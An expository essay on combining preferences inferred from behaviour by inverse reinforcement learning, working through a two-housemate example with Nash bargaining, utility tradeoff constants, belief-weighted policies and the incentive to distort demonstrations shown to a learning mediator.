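We can try this on the housemates by letting one unit of Ben's estimated reward be worth k units of Ann's. The sum is highest for quiet if k is below 1.6, for tea if k is between 1.6 and about 2.1, and for guests above that. A mediator who is confident only that k lies between 0.5 and 1.5 can recommend a quiet evening. If k could be anything up to 4, any of the three options could have the highest sum. But if Ann has an operation the next morning, and quiet is worth 20 units more than guests to her instead of 2, quiet beats guests for every k below 20.

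Pivato leaves open why the ranking is incomplete. There may be a true value of k that nobody knows, or there may be no fact about it except in extreme cases. If a true value exists, we could assign probabilities to the candidates and take an average, but the result can depend on whose unit we hold fixed. Suppose k is equally likely to be 1 or 4. Measured in Ann's units, guests are worth an average of 2.5 to Ben, which beats her 2 for quiet. Measured in Ben's units, guests are worth 1 to him, and quiet is worth either 2 or 0.5 to Ann, for an average of 1.25, so quiet wins. Averaging over the possible exchange rates therefore requires first choosing a common unit, which was the original problem.

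### Witnesses to one truth, or parties to a conflict

The discussion so far has treated Ann and Ben as two people who want different things. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, give disagreement another meaning. They assume one true reward function with weights w*, and give each person i a slightly distorted copy of it:

wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ

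The distortions ηᵢ are random and independent, and each person behaves optimally for their own distorted copy. The motivation for this is an analogy that John Rawls drew between morality and language. Competent speakers share a grammar but make slips when they are tired or distracted, and people may likewise share moral rules that they apply imperfectly.

If this is right, pooling is sensible. Noothigattu and colleagues show that any IRL method that matches the average feature counts of all the demonstrations, including maximum entropy, produces a policy nearly as good as copying a randomly chosen person. The theorem guarantees this only for large groups. With two features and a discount factor of 0.9, a group of about 53,000 people is enough to be 95 per cent sure of coming within 1 of the reward from copying a random person, on a scale where total rewards can reach about 14. If the distortions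 are small, copying a random person is fairly good by the true reward, but a gap remains however many people take part.

No method can close the gap in general, although Noothigattu and colleagues had expected that a cleverer one could and spent considerable effort trying to prove it. In their counterexample, one option is moderately good in two respects, while each of two others is excellent in one respect and slightly bad in the other. The true weights value both respects equally, so the moderate option is best. But anyone whose distorted weights favour one respect strongly enough prefers the option that excels in it, and the options can be arranged so that exactly a third of people choose each. Noothigattu and colleagues then extend the example so that two different true reward functions, with different best options, produce the same three-way split, which means that even data from infinitely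 many people couldn't show which was true.

Their assumption excludes people whose rewards differ widely, and they say that pooling such people may not produce coherent behaviour. Suppose that nine housemates behave like Ann and one behaves like Ben. Pooling their records gives 819 quiet evenings out of 1,000, and a single reward function in which quiet is worth 1.5 more than guests. A machine that maximises it arranges a quiet evening every night. This is reasonable if all ten are witnesses to one truth about how people ought to live in a shared flat, because nine witnesses outweigh one. But if they simply have different tastes, the tenth housemate never gets what he wants, and the pooled reward function does not record his loss.

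The methods that keep people's estimates separate give him very different results. Quantile fairness still gives him guests on half of the evenings, because it depends only on the lowest score and not on how many people are on each side. Alamdari and colleagues also adapt the proportional veto core, a rule under which any group containing a given share of the people can veto the same share of the policies. The nine can veto every policy with less than 90 per cent quiet evenings and the tenth can veto every policy with more, so he gets guests on one evening in ten.

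We can't tell from behaviour alone whether people disagree because some are mistaken or because their tastes differ, since a separate reward function for each person fits the records either way. Pooling the data in effect treats the minority as mistaken.

### Keeping conflicting estimates apart

Estimates for the same person can also conflict. In an example from *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021), Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may say this to impress her friends, or she may eat cake because she gives in to temptation. At least one of the two inferences, from her words or from her choices, rests on a bad assumption and leads to a confident but wrong estimate. Bayes' rule combines independent evidence by multiplying the likelihoods, which works badly here because every candidate reward function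 is very improbable according to one source or the other.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues prefer to consider a wider range of reward functions. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, simulates behaviour under each of the two estimated reward functions, mixes the simulated records in a random proportion, and runs maximum-entropy IRL on the mixture. Repeating this with new proportions yields a distribution over reward functions. A machine can then act where these functions agree, avoid steps that would make any of them impossible to pursue later, and ask before going further.

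Suppose Ann's log implies, as before, that quiet is worth 2 more to her than guests, while her diary implies that guests are worth 1 more than quiet. The mixtures contain between 27 and 88 per cent quiet evenings, so the distribution runs from 1 in favour of guests to 2 in favour of quiet. If she is the procrastinating Ann, her real preference is at the guests end of this range, which the log alone would have excluded.

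The method guarantees that following any reward function in the distribution is never worse, by the person's true reward, than following the worse of the two original estimates, provided that the machine uses the same noise level throughout. This limits the damage from averaging, which could otherwise produce behaviour that neither estimate supports. The guarantee doesn't help if both estimates are wrong in the same way. In a simulated kitchen, one estimate gave cake a high value, the other gave toast a high value, and both gave pasta a small positive value. The machine turned its flour into dough, which is useful for cake or toast but makes pasta impossible. That was a mistake if the person wanted only pasta. A more cautious version, which combines the two estimates feature by feature, left the flour alone. However, a machine that allows for more possibilities can do less before it has to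 ask.

If Ben's log, which also favours guests by 1, replaces Ann's diary, the calculation returns the same distribution, but the distribution means something different. Ann is now guaranteed nothing better than letting Ben decide every evening. When both estimates were of Ann's values, a conversation with her might have shown which was closer to the truth, but the estimates for Ann and Ben can both be correct. If the machine still maximises expected reward over this distribution, it is again adding the housemates' utilities, weighted by its probabilities.

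## What happens when bargaining starts from inferred preferences?

To add up Ann's and Ben's utilities, a mediator needs a rate of exchange between their units, which can't be inferred from records of what each does alone. Negotiation seems not to require one, because Ann and Ben can each compare a proposal with what they would get if the talks failed, without knowing whose gain is bigger. A mediator who wants to recommend an outcome still has to infer several things about each housemate, some of which are harder to infer than a taste for quiet evenings.

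### A bargain without a common unit

The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much two people should each expect to gain when they can cooperate in more than one way. In his solution, they choose the outcome with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point:

(u_Ann − d_Ann) × (u_Ben − d_Ben)

Here u is what an outcome is worth to each person, and d is what each gets if the talks fail. The possible outcomes include lotteries, such as a coin toss between two evenings.

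Suppose the only options are quiet and guests. Each housemate values their favourite at 1 and the other option at 0. If they can't agree, they spend the evening quarrelling, which each finds as bad as the other's favourite, so both disagreement values are 0. If they choose quiet with probability p, Ann's expected value is p and Ben's is 1 − p. The product p(1 − p) is highest when p is one half, so they toss a coin, which is worth 0.5 to each.

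The observer originally estimated 2 for Ann and 1 for Ben, so the product is 2p(1 − p), which is also highest at one half. If Ben's β is really 0.25, his figure is 4 and the product becomes 8p(1 − p), so the answer is still a coin toss. The same change in β reversed the result when the mediator added the utilities.

Nash derived the product from three conditions. There must be no other available outcome that both people would prefer. If the situation looks the same from both sides, they must gain equally. Removing options they would not have chosen anyway must not change their choice.

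Since units are arbitrary, we can choose them so that the outcome with the highest product is worth 1 to each person. No available outcome can then have a total above 2, because mixing a little of it into (1, 1) would push the product above 1. All the available outcomes therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which the best equal division is (1, 1). By the second condition, the two people would choose (1, 1) from the larger set. Reducing that set to the available outcomes removes only outcomes they did not choose, so by the third condition they still choose (1, 1).

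In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter their belongings, including a bat worth 2 to each of them. Once they have settled the other trades, Bill gains 12 and Jack 5 if Jack gets the bat, or 14 and 3 if Bill keeps it. The gains add up to 17 either way, but their product is 60 if Jack gets the bat and 42 if Bill keeps it, so Nash's solution gives Jack the bat.

Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's tastes, which a mediator working from a log of evenings does not.

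### How one wrong number can hurt both

Suppose there is also a compromise, worth 0.6 to each housemate, in which guests come but leave at ten. The product of the housemates' utilities is then 0.36, compared with 0.25 for the coin toss, and no mixture of the three options does better. Nash's solution is therefore to have guests until ten every time.

Suppose the mediator gets Ann's value right but infers 0.3 for Ben. The product for the compromise falls to 0.18, so the mediator recommends tossing a coin. Each housemate then gets 0.5 instead of 0.6.

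By misjudging one option, the mediator has picked an outcome that is worse for both Ann and Ben than another they could have had, so Ann has reason to care whether the estimates for Ben are accurate. An error about units has a different effect. If a mediator adds utilities with the wrong weights, the result is unfair to someone, but there is still no other option that both would prefer.

Small errors do no harm here, because the solution is still guests until ten if the mediator infers any value of 0.5 or more for Ben. Between 0.4 and 0.5, the solution mixes the compromise with an occasional full party. Below 0.4, it no longer includes the compromise.

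An error large enough to matter is still quite likely. Suppose Ben is Boltzmann-rational with a β of 1, a full party is worth 1 more to him than a quiet evening, and the mediator knows all this. Given a choice between a quiet evening and the compromise of having guests until ten, he would choose the guests about 65% of the time. If the mediator estimated the compromise's value from 100 such choices, the estimate would fall below 0.4 about one time in seven by chance alone. Ben's actual log is even less informative because it has no evenings when the guests had to leave at ten.

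Ann and Ben's one protection against this mistake is that either of them can suggest having guests until ten instead of the coin toss. They lose that protection if a machine arranges the evening without asking them.

### What each gets if the talks fail

Return to the two original options, and suppose that when talks fail Ben sometimes invites people anyway. The failure is then worth 0.3 to him and still 0 to Ann. The product is now p(0.7 − p), which is highest at p = 0.35. Ann's share falls from 0.5 to 0.35 and Ben's rises to 0.65, although neither of them likes anything more or less than before. For moderate values the general formula is

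p = ½(1 + d_Ann − d_Ben)

so an error of 0.1 in either disagreement value moves the split by 0.05.

A good compromise reduces the effect. When having guests until ten is an option, the bargaining solution is at first to choose it every evening. Raising Ben's disagreement value to 0.3 changes the solution to guests until ten on seven evenings in eight and a full party on the eighth. Ann's share falls from 0.6 to 0.525, half as much as it would fall without the compromise.

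An error in the other direction can make the talks fail. If failure is worth 0.6 to Ben but the mediator assumes 0, the proposed coin toss gives him only 0.5, so he does better by refusing, and Ann gets nothing. With the right figure, the mediator would have proposed quiet on a fifth of the evenings, which both would prefer to failure.

Ordinary behaviour does not show these values. Each log covers evenings when the other housemate was away, so there was nobody to disagree with. A log of their evenings together would help only if their talks had failed often enough for the observer to see what followed. What Ben gets from a failure also depends on what Ann does about it. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his theory to situations where threats can play a role. If Ben can threaten a party every night and Ann can threaten to call the landlord, a mediator needs to know whether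 either of them is bluffing.

The zero could be put somewhere else. In *The Pursuit of Happiness* (2020), the cognitive scientist Louis Narens and the philosopher Brian Skyrms propose multiplying people's utilities after measuring each from the border between pleasure and pain. An experience lies on that border if having it is neither better nor worse than having no experience. *Does utilitarianism need a rethink?*, Browning and Veit's 2021 review of the book, lists the method's limits. The method can't combine pleasures with pains, so it doesn't apply to the housemates if parties are actually unpleasant for Ann. It also can't compare groups with different members. And it has trouble with chance, as the coin toss shows. Before the toss, each housemate has an expected utility of 0.5 and the product is 0.25, but however the coin lands, one of them gets 0, so the product is 0. Nash's theory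 uses the expectations from before the toss.

### Gambles that the log does not contain

In Nash's theory, a value of 0.6 for guests until ten means that Ben is indifferent between having guests until ten for certain and a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of a full party and a 40 per cent chance of a quiet evening. The number reflects his attitude to risk as well as how much he enjoys himself.

The mediator might have arrived at 0.3 because the shorter evening gives Ben only three tenths of the enjoyment of a full party. But Ben might dislike uncertainty so much that he would still choose the shorter evening over any gamble with less than a 60 per cent chance of the party. In that case, 0.3 would be a correct estimate of his enjoyment but the wrong number for Nash's formula.

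Attitudes to risk also change how people divide things. Suppose the landlord offers the housemates £100 if they can agree how to share it. If utility is proportional to money for both, they split it equally, as Nash observed. If Ben is cautious and his utility is the square root of what he receives, the product of their utilities is highest when Ann gets about £67 and Ben £33. A mediator may well object to Nash's solution because it gives Ben £17 less for being cautious, but a mediator who simply leaves risk out is using a different rule without having chosen it.

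Could an observer infer attitudes to risk from behaviour as well? Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most IRL models assume people care only about their average total reward. They propose that a person instead maximises

E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)]

where the r's are the rewards at each of H steps and U is an increasing function. If U is a straight line, the person is indifferent to risk. If it flattens out as the total grows, the person avoids risk, and if it steepens, the person seeks it.

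Lazzati and Metelli give the example of someone choosing between €50 for certain and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to be more willing to gamble if they have already collected €1,000 than if they have collected nothing. The usual IRL models can't describe this, because they assume a person's choice depends only on the present state. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory how they would act in a five-step problem with monetary rewards, and for 10 of them the answer depended on how much they had already earned. The sample is small, and the participants only described what they would do, but the result gives some reason to doubt the standard assumption.

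Lazzati and Metelli's method infers U when the observer already knows the reward function, but demonstrations in one environment do not fully determine U. Two versions of U that fit the demonstrations equally well can imply entirely different behaviour in another environment. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this ambiguity would disappear if the observer knew the person's best policies in every possible environment. More realistically, demonstrations in a few more environments should reduce it.

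The mediator is trying to find out Ben's reward function. Lazzati and Metelli call inferring reward and risk attitude together the most interesting and challenging version of the problem, and leave it open, though they cite earlier attempts that use other models of behaviour. The housemates' logs also have a more basic defect, because Ben picks quiet or guests each evening and always gets what he picked. Lazzati and Metelli prove that when every action has a certain result, risk attitude, represented by U, makes no difference to which policy is best. Under this model, no number of such evenings would reveal what Ben thinks of a coin toss, so the mediator would have to offer him one to find out.

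### How two people might agree on a rate

In couples and shared houses, one person washes up because the other seems to hate it more, and they rarely calculate products of utilities to decide. In *Accommodation dynamics for comparing utilities with others*, Narens and Skyrms (2018) model how two people, Adam and Eve, could come to agree on comparisons like this.

The model uses an idea that Harsanyi published in 1953. Besides his preferences about his own life, Adam has preferences about being Adam in one situation or Eve in another, with her tastes. Choices among lotteries over all these possibilities would place his outcomes and hers on a single scale, u. Adam's tradeoff constant is the distance between Eve's best and worst outcomes on that scale, divided by the distance between his own:

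a₀ = [u(E_max) − u(E_min)] / [u(A_max) − u(A_min)]

If a₀ is 2, Adam thinks that Eve has twice as much at stake between her best and worst outcomes as he has between his. This number does not depend on how he sets up his scale, because a constant added to u cancels in each difference and a positive factor multiplying u cancels in the ratio. Eve's own scale, v, gives her figure for the same ratio, e₀.

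The two figures may differ. If Adam and Eve each think that they themselves have more at stake, nobody does the dishes. If each thinks the other does, both insist on washing up. They talk about it, and each moves towards the other's figure. Let d be the gap between the two figures. Narens and Skyrms require only that the next gap be f(d), where

- f is continuous,
- f(d) is less than d whenever d is positive, and
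- f(0) is 0.

They prove that the gap then shrinks to zero. The gaps keep falling but can't go below zero, so they approach some limit r. Because f is continuous, applying it to these gaps gives results that approach f(r). Those results are the later gaps, which approach r, so f(r) = r, which is true only when r is zero.

Continuity prevents Adam and Eve from making progress forever without agreeing. Suppose they start with a gap of 3 and halve the amount above 1 each time. The gaps are 3, 2, 1.5, 1.25 and so on, always shrinking but never below 1. A continuous f that produced this sequence would have to leave a gap of 1 unchanged, which the second condition forbids.

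In an example with fixed rates, Adam moves an eighth of the gap towards Eve in each round and Eve moves two eighths towards him, so the gap falls to five eighths of its previous size. Suppose Adam starts at 1 and Eve at 4. Suppose also that a machine runs the process on their behalf and wrongly puts Eve's starting figure at 10:

| Round | Adam | Eve | Adam, if the machine starts Eve at 10 | Eve, if the machine starts her at 10 |
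|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.38 | 3.25 | 2.13 | 7.75 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 2.78 | 2.83 | 6.34 |
| 5 | 1.90 | 2.19 | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| Limit | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Adam covers a third of the distance and Eve two thirds, so they settle at (2a₀ + e₀)/3. A third of any error in Eve's starting figure therefore remains in the agreement. If they swapped rates, so that Adam conceded more, two thirds of the error would remain.

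Suppose they have to choose between two plans. One gives Adam his best outcome instead of his worst, and the other makes Eve better off by a third of her range. At the correct rate of 2, Eve's gain is worth two thirds of Adam's range, so they choose his plan. At the mistaken rate of 4, it is worth four thirds, so they choose hers. Any starting figure above 7 for Eve would also reverse the decision.

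In both cases the two figures end up equal, and nothing in the final agreement shows that one of the starting figures was wrong. The process removes disagreement between Adam and Eve but never checks either figure against anything else.

Convergence also depends on what Narens and Skyrms call good will. If both spouses move away from each other's figures, perhaps for strategic reasons, they will likely divorce. If only one accommodates, they may or may not agree. The rates at which they accommodate each other can also change, and by varying them the couple can reach any figure between their two starting points. So even perfect estimates of those starting points would give a mediator only a range of possible agreements, unless the mediator also knew how readily each person gives way.

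With three people, the conversion rates have to be consistent. Suppose Adam and Eve agree to convert her utilities to his by multiplying by 2, and Adam and Susanne agree to convert his to hers by multiplying by 2. Eve's utilities must then be multiplied by 4 to convert them to Susanne's, but Eve and Susanne, talking separately, may have settled on 3. The problem is easier when a newcomer joins people whose rates are already consistent, since they only need to place her on their existing scale. For a group that forms all at once, Narens and Skyrms show that the process still converges if everyone responsible for an extreme figure moves it towards the average. In a large group, though, people may not know each other's figures.

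### Can behaviour supply the tradeoff constants?

Applying IRL to Ann's log gives, at best, the distances between her own outcomes. That isn't enough for the starting figures, because a tradeoff constant also requires measuring Ben's range on Ann's scale. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, makes the same point about utilities inferred from choices among lotteries.

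An observer would need choices in which Ann trades her own outcomes against Ben's. Some ordinary choices come close, though nobody ever chooses between being Ann on a quiet evening and being Ben at a party. Suppose that on a hundred evenings when both are at home, Ann has the final say, and she chooses quiet on 62 of them instead of the usual 88. The log odds of her choosing quiet fall from 2 to about 0.5, so Ben's presence has reduced her preference for quiet by 1.5. Dividing this by her own range of 2 gives a tradeoff constant of 0.75. Her β cancels out if it is the same on both kinds of evening.

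The calculation assumes that Ann gives Ben's interests as much weight as her own. If she gives them half as much, she must think his range is 1.5 times hers, since half of 1.5 is 0.75. She would then believe that Ben has more at stake than she does, whereas equal weight implies that she believes he has less. From her choices we can infer only the product of how much she thinks he has at stake and how much weight she gives his interests. She may also be giving way because she expects a favour later, a motive that Narens and Skyrms mention for Adam's washing up, or because she wants to avoid an argument.

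In their model the starting figures come from conversation, since they assume that Adam and Eve can tell each other about their extended preferences. A mediator could likewise ask Ann how Ben's stake compares with hers. IRL would then estimate how each housemate values the options relative to one another, such as guests until ten compared with quiet, and the housemates would supply the rate for converting between one person's scale and the other's.

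Another possibility is to assume that people are alike. Gandjour discusses the philosopher Mauro Rossi's argument that we can't interpret other people's behaviour without believing that they would form the same preferences as us in the same circumstances. If that belief is justified, we can compare the strength of different people's preferences. Gandjour objects that a mediator must also compare people in different circumstances, and that Rossi's principle then gives only the relative strength of each person's own preferences. The housemates are a problem for this proposal too, because they live in the same flat with the same possible guests and want opposite things. The circumstances that explain the difference must come from earlier in their lives, where an observer can't easily check whether they match.

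### Is there a right rate to be wrong about?

In 2008 Narens and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce suggested that there is no correct rate. They hypothesized that people who have known each other for a long time settle into a convention and then mistake it for a fact about whose feelings are stronger. Narens and Skyrms call this a viable possibility, though their theorem doesn't depend on it. They think it is more productive to treat comparisons between people as social contracts, which can be useful even though many other contracts would have worked. According to Browning and Veit, Narens and Skyrms go further in the 2020 book and deny that there is any truth of the matter, writing that of the many possible conventions "none is truer than another".

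Narens and Luce also proposed a test using three people, where each pair has settled on a rate it considers objective. If comparisons reflect a fact, the rates for two of the pairs should predict the rate for the third. Narens and Skyrms say that such data are hard to find. A mismatch would show only that at least one pair was wrong, and there could still be a right answer.

Browning and Veit struggle to make sense of the claim that there is no fact, measurable or not, about how intense two people's experiences are. They argue that people's similar anatomy and shared evolutionary history could ground such facts, and that neuroscience may one day measure them. They admit that success isn't guaranteed and that earlier claims to have measured feelings directly were premature. Their argument is about the intensity of pleasure and pain, but the tradeoff constant compares ranges of preference,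 which include attitudes to risk and wishes that have nothing to do with how someone feels. Even if brain scans could show how intense Adam's and Eve's feelings are, they might not be enough to determine the tradeoff constant.

Extreme cases seem to be a more serious problem for the view that the rate is only a convention. In Pivato's example, Zara was safe and healthy and Juan was in a concentration camp. If two people both began with the opinion that Juan's suffering hardly counts, they would converge on it, and someone who denies that any rate is correct could not call them mistaken. Under the theorem, people would reach agreement by this process whether or not a correct rate exists, so their agreement is poor evidence that they have found one and no evidence that there isn't one.

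How we should judge the machine's error about Eve depends on whether a true rate exists. Suppose one does, and it equals 3.5. Then the machine was wrong about what Eve thinks when it started her at 10, but the error led to 4, which is closer to the truth than the 2 that she and Adam would have reached by themselves. If there is no true rate, 4 can't be a wrong answer about how much Eve has at stake. It is still the wrong outcome, because on this view an agreement gets its authority from the people who make it, and Eve never held the opinion that the machine attributed to her. She could correct that error if someone asked her, whereas an error about a true rate would be harder for anyone to correct.

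### When the parties expect different things

So far, the housemates have wanted different things but agreed about what would happen. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, consider a machine that acts for two people with different beliefs as well as different utilities. They ask which policies are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for the other. When the two people share their beliefs, the answer is Harsanyi's, a weighted sum of utilities with fixed weights. When they don't, the machine must choose at each step whatever maximises

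w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂]

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, and o is everything the machine has observed so far. P₁(o) is the probability of those observations under the first person's original beliefs, given the machine's own actions. E₁[U₁] is the utility the first person would expect from the step, according to their own beliefs. Whoever predicted the observations better therefore gains influence over what happens next.

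In the paper's example, Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake. A whole cake is worth 30 to each of them, half is worth 20 and none is worth 0. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If they split it, each gets 20. If they agree that Alice takes all of a red cake and Bob all of a green one, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet. No fixed weights on their utilities would give both of them an expected 27.

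If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, Alice ends up with nine times Bob's weight, and the machine gives her the whole cake. This happens only if they disagree fairly strongly. If each had been only 60 per cent confident, Alice's weight would have been 1.5 times Bob's, and the machine would still have split the cake, because it gives her the whole cake only when the ratio is more than 2.

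The housemates' bet might be about whether the neighbours will complain. Suppose Ann thinks any party has an 80 per cent chance of bringing a complaint, Ben thinks the chance is 20 per cent, and they start with equal weights. After one complaint, Ann's weight is four times Ben's. If both treat the parties as independent and each of the first three brings a complaint, her weight is then 64 times his, and the machine arranges quiet evenings from then on. Ben still wants company as much as he did at the start, when he accepted the bet because he expected to win.

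This makes inferred beliefs riskier than they look. Suppose Ben expects complaints as much as Ann does but doesn't mind them, and the observer wrongly infers that he throws parties because he thinks the neighbours won't complain. At the first complaint, the machine cuts his weight to a quarter of Ann's, as if he had lost a bet that the neighbours wouldn't complain, which he would never have made.

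The theorem also assumes that the two people know each other's beliefs and still disagree. That is unrealistic if Ben has never heard about the complaints from before he moved in. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), which presents the same result, lists this among several unsolved problems. A person with useful information might trade it for more weight, but the theorem doesn't determine the terms. The machine would still have to learn everyone's utilities and beliefs, and Critch suggests something like cooperative IRL for this. Pareto optimality alone is a weak requirement, since a machine that serves Ann and disregards Ben can satisfy it. The starting weights must also leave each person better off than if the talks had failed, so the mediator needs the disagreement values after all.

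Critch adds that someone who unknowingly follows such a policy might experience the changing weights as discovering an answer to a moral question. Narens and Luce suspected something similar of couples who mistake their convention for a fact. After three complaints, Ann may feel that she has been proved right about how people ought to live in a shared flat, although the evidence was only about the neighbours.

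Critch and Russell think that making such bets explicit could help people reach agreements, provided they stay willing to honour the agreements after the bets are settled. Ben has little reason to honour his after the third complaint. If he can walk away, what he can expect from reopening the talks depends on his disagreement value at that point, which the neighbours' three complaints may also have changed.

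## Do people still show their real preferences when their behaviour will be counted?

Ben had guests on 73 of his hundred evenings, which at a β of 1 makes guests worth 1 more to him than quiet. Suppose he had known in advance that a mediator would add this figure to Ann's 2 in favour of quiet, then use the total to arrange their evenings together. By having guests on 16 more evenings, 89 in all, he could have raised his figure to 2.1 and tipped the total in favour of guests.

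A person teaching a machine that serves only her has no motive to mislead it about her preferences. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, she and the machine share a payoff, so if she departs from what she would do alone, as the person making paperclips did, she does so to help the machine learn. But a machine that serves both housemates maximises some combination of their rewards, so Ben does best if it overestimates how much he likes company.

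Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study situations like this, in which one machine acts for several people without knowing their rewards. In their basic model, everyone first gives demonstrations and the machine then acts. Each person gains from both stages:

U = α × (value of my own demonstration to me) + (1 − α) × (value to me of what the machine does)

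The weight α rises with the number of demonstrations and falls with the number of times the machine acts. If the mediator watches Ben for 100 evenings and then arranges another 1,000, α is 1/11. The second term depends on Ann's demonstrations as well as Ben's, so they are playing a game against each other even if they never discuss it.

### What Gibbard's theorem rules out

A dominant strategy serves a person at least as well as any other, whatever everybody else does, so a person who has one doesn't need to guess how others will behave. In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that very few collective procedures give everyone a dominant strategy. Fickinger and colleagues apply his theorem to demonstrations. When α is small enough, a deterministic procedure gives everyone a dominant strategy only if it restricts the outcome to two options or lets one person decide. A later theorem of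 Gibbard's covers procedures that involve chance. These may mix the two kinds, for example by tossing a coin and then following the winner's log.

Ann and Ben don't escape the problem by having only two options, because a dominant strategy need not be honest. If the mediator adds up the figures and the log itself hardly matters to Ben, his dominant strategy is to have guests every evening. Ann's is to stay in every evening. Neither has to guess what the other will do, but two logs of 100 to 0 don't show who cares more.

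With three options, a person's best strategy can depend on what other people choose. Suppose three housemates vote on quiet, tea and guests, and draw lots if there is a tie. One of them likes guests best and tea second best. If the other two vote for quiet and tea, voting for guests produces a three-way tie, while voting for tea guarantees her tea. If they vote for quiet and guests, she should vote for guests.

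### Demonstrations that overshoot

Gibbard's theorem applies when the demonstration hardly matters. To see what happens when it does matter, Fickinger and colleagues simulated two people on a 5-by-6 grid, with three features describing each square. Each person demonstrated one route, with a horizon of 40 steps. The machine fitted one reward function to both routes by maximum-entropy inference and followed the best policy for that function. A solver then searched for the second person's best route, given the first person's.

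The second person's weights on the three features were 0.9, 1 and 0. When the first person cared only about the first feature, the second did best by taking the route she would have taken alone. When the first person cared only about the third feature, the solver found that she did better by distorting her route. This is probably because the two people's preferences overlapped in the first case, so she had little reason to distort her route. The solver's answers are approximate and the grid is tiny, so the experiment shows that people can manipulate this kind of inference, but not how often they would gain by it.

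A follow-up, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), explains which way the distortion goes. When two people demonstrate, maximum-entropy inference matches the average of their feature counts. If one of them wants the machine's counts to match her own ideal, she should therefore demonstrate twice that ideal minus her partner's counts.

Suppose a mediator pools the housemates' logs, and Ben wants the pooled log to show guests on 73 per cent of evenings, like his own. Ann had guests on 12 of her 100 evenings, so Ben would need guests on 134 evenings, but he has only 100. If he has guests on all of them, the pooled share rises to 56 per cent, and a machine that maximises the fitted reward would arrange guests every night. With honest logs, the share would have been 42.5 per cent, and the machine would have arranged quiet evenings.

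The complexity of real problems may not stop people from working out how to cheat. The follow-up gives an algorithm that finds the best distortion in polynomial time, so the computing time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. People can also distort their behaviour without an algorithm. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, and within 24 hours a group of pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues attribute this partly to the pranksters sending extreme messages, knowing that the system would learn from them.

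### Making the demonstration matter

Ben has to live through the parties he throws for the log. Fickinger and colleagues propose to use this as a safeguard, by learning from situations in which misleading behaviour costs people something at once. Let c be the weight that a person puts on the demonstration relative to what the machine does later. In a problem with a single choice, let M be the most that the machine's action could be worth to her and γ the gap between her best option and the next best. Lying costs her at least cγ and gains her at most M, so if

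c > M/γ

she should always demonstrate her real favourite, whatever procedure the machine uses.

Even a smaller loss from misrepresenting one's preferences helps keep behaviour honest. In the vote between quiet, tea and guests, suppose each person's utilities for the three options add up to 1. If the other two voters split their votes between the options one person likes less, her honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average. Voting for her second choice makes it win, which gives her its utility, u₂. If voting is only an announcement, she does better by lying whenever u₂ is above 1/3, which is true for a third of all possible utility functions.

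Now suppose that she also has to spend an evening doing whatever she votes for. Honesty is worth u₁ + 1/3 and lying is worth 2u₂. Someone with utilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would have lied in the announced vote, but now gets 0.83 for honesty and 0.8 for lying. The share of utility functions for which lying can pay falls to one ninth, the figure in the follow-up. (The first paper put the reduction itself at one ninth, which this calculation doesn't support.)

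To remove the incentive, the demonstrations have to far outnumber the machine's actions. If a person's best option is worth at most 1 and beats the next by more than 0.1, the first paper's result requires more than 20 demonstrations for each action the machine takes. In a later run of the grid experiment, the second person became honest only when c was above about 100. Under most proposals for using inferred values, a machine would observe people for a while and then act for them for years, so its actions would outnumber the demonstrations.

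The safeguard is also weaker against exaggeration than against lies about what one likes best. If Ben's 27 quiet evenings were slips, as in the Boltzmann model, replacing sixteen of them with parties makes him better off. If he instead had good private reasons for staying in, as in the economists' version of the model, he would give up the sixteen evenings where those reasons were weakest and lose about 8 units of reward in total. He gains 1 unit on average for every evening that the mediator then switches from quiet to guests, so about eight such evenings make up that loss. Even if he had guests on all hundred evenings, he would lose only about 31 units.

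Honest demonstrations of people's favourites can still leave out information the machine needs. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total value, but neither person will demonstrate it because each prefers another option. Fickinger and colleagues design a procedure in which the machine carries out a person's choice only if she hasn't chosen it before. People prefer to have good things sooner, so they choose in order of preference and reveal their full rankings. With m options, the best possible total is then at most √(m log m) times the total the machine achieves on average, up to a constant factor.

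### How real users behave

Recommendation systems offer some evidence about real people, because users often know that the system is learning from their clicks. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player, recruited 750 people to use it and analysed data from 657 of them. The researchers told different groups different things, but the player chose songs at random whatever people did, so differences between the groups came from what they had been told.

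In the second of two five-minute sessions, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs and the second group 6.4. Separately, the researchers had told half of all participants to expect personal recommendations at the end. This half gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds.

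People who expected recommendations also clicked more on the player's other controls, which the instructions never mentioned, so a wish to please the researchers may explain some of the participants' behaviour but not all of it. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapted their behaviour on real platforms, and some said they ignored things they liked so that they wouldn't see too many similar ones.

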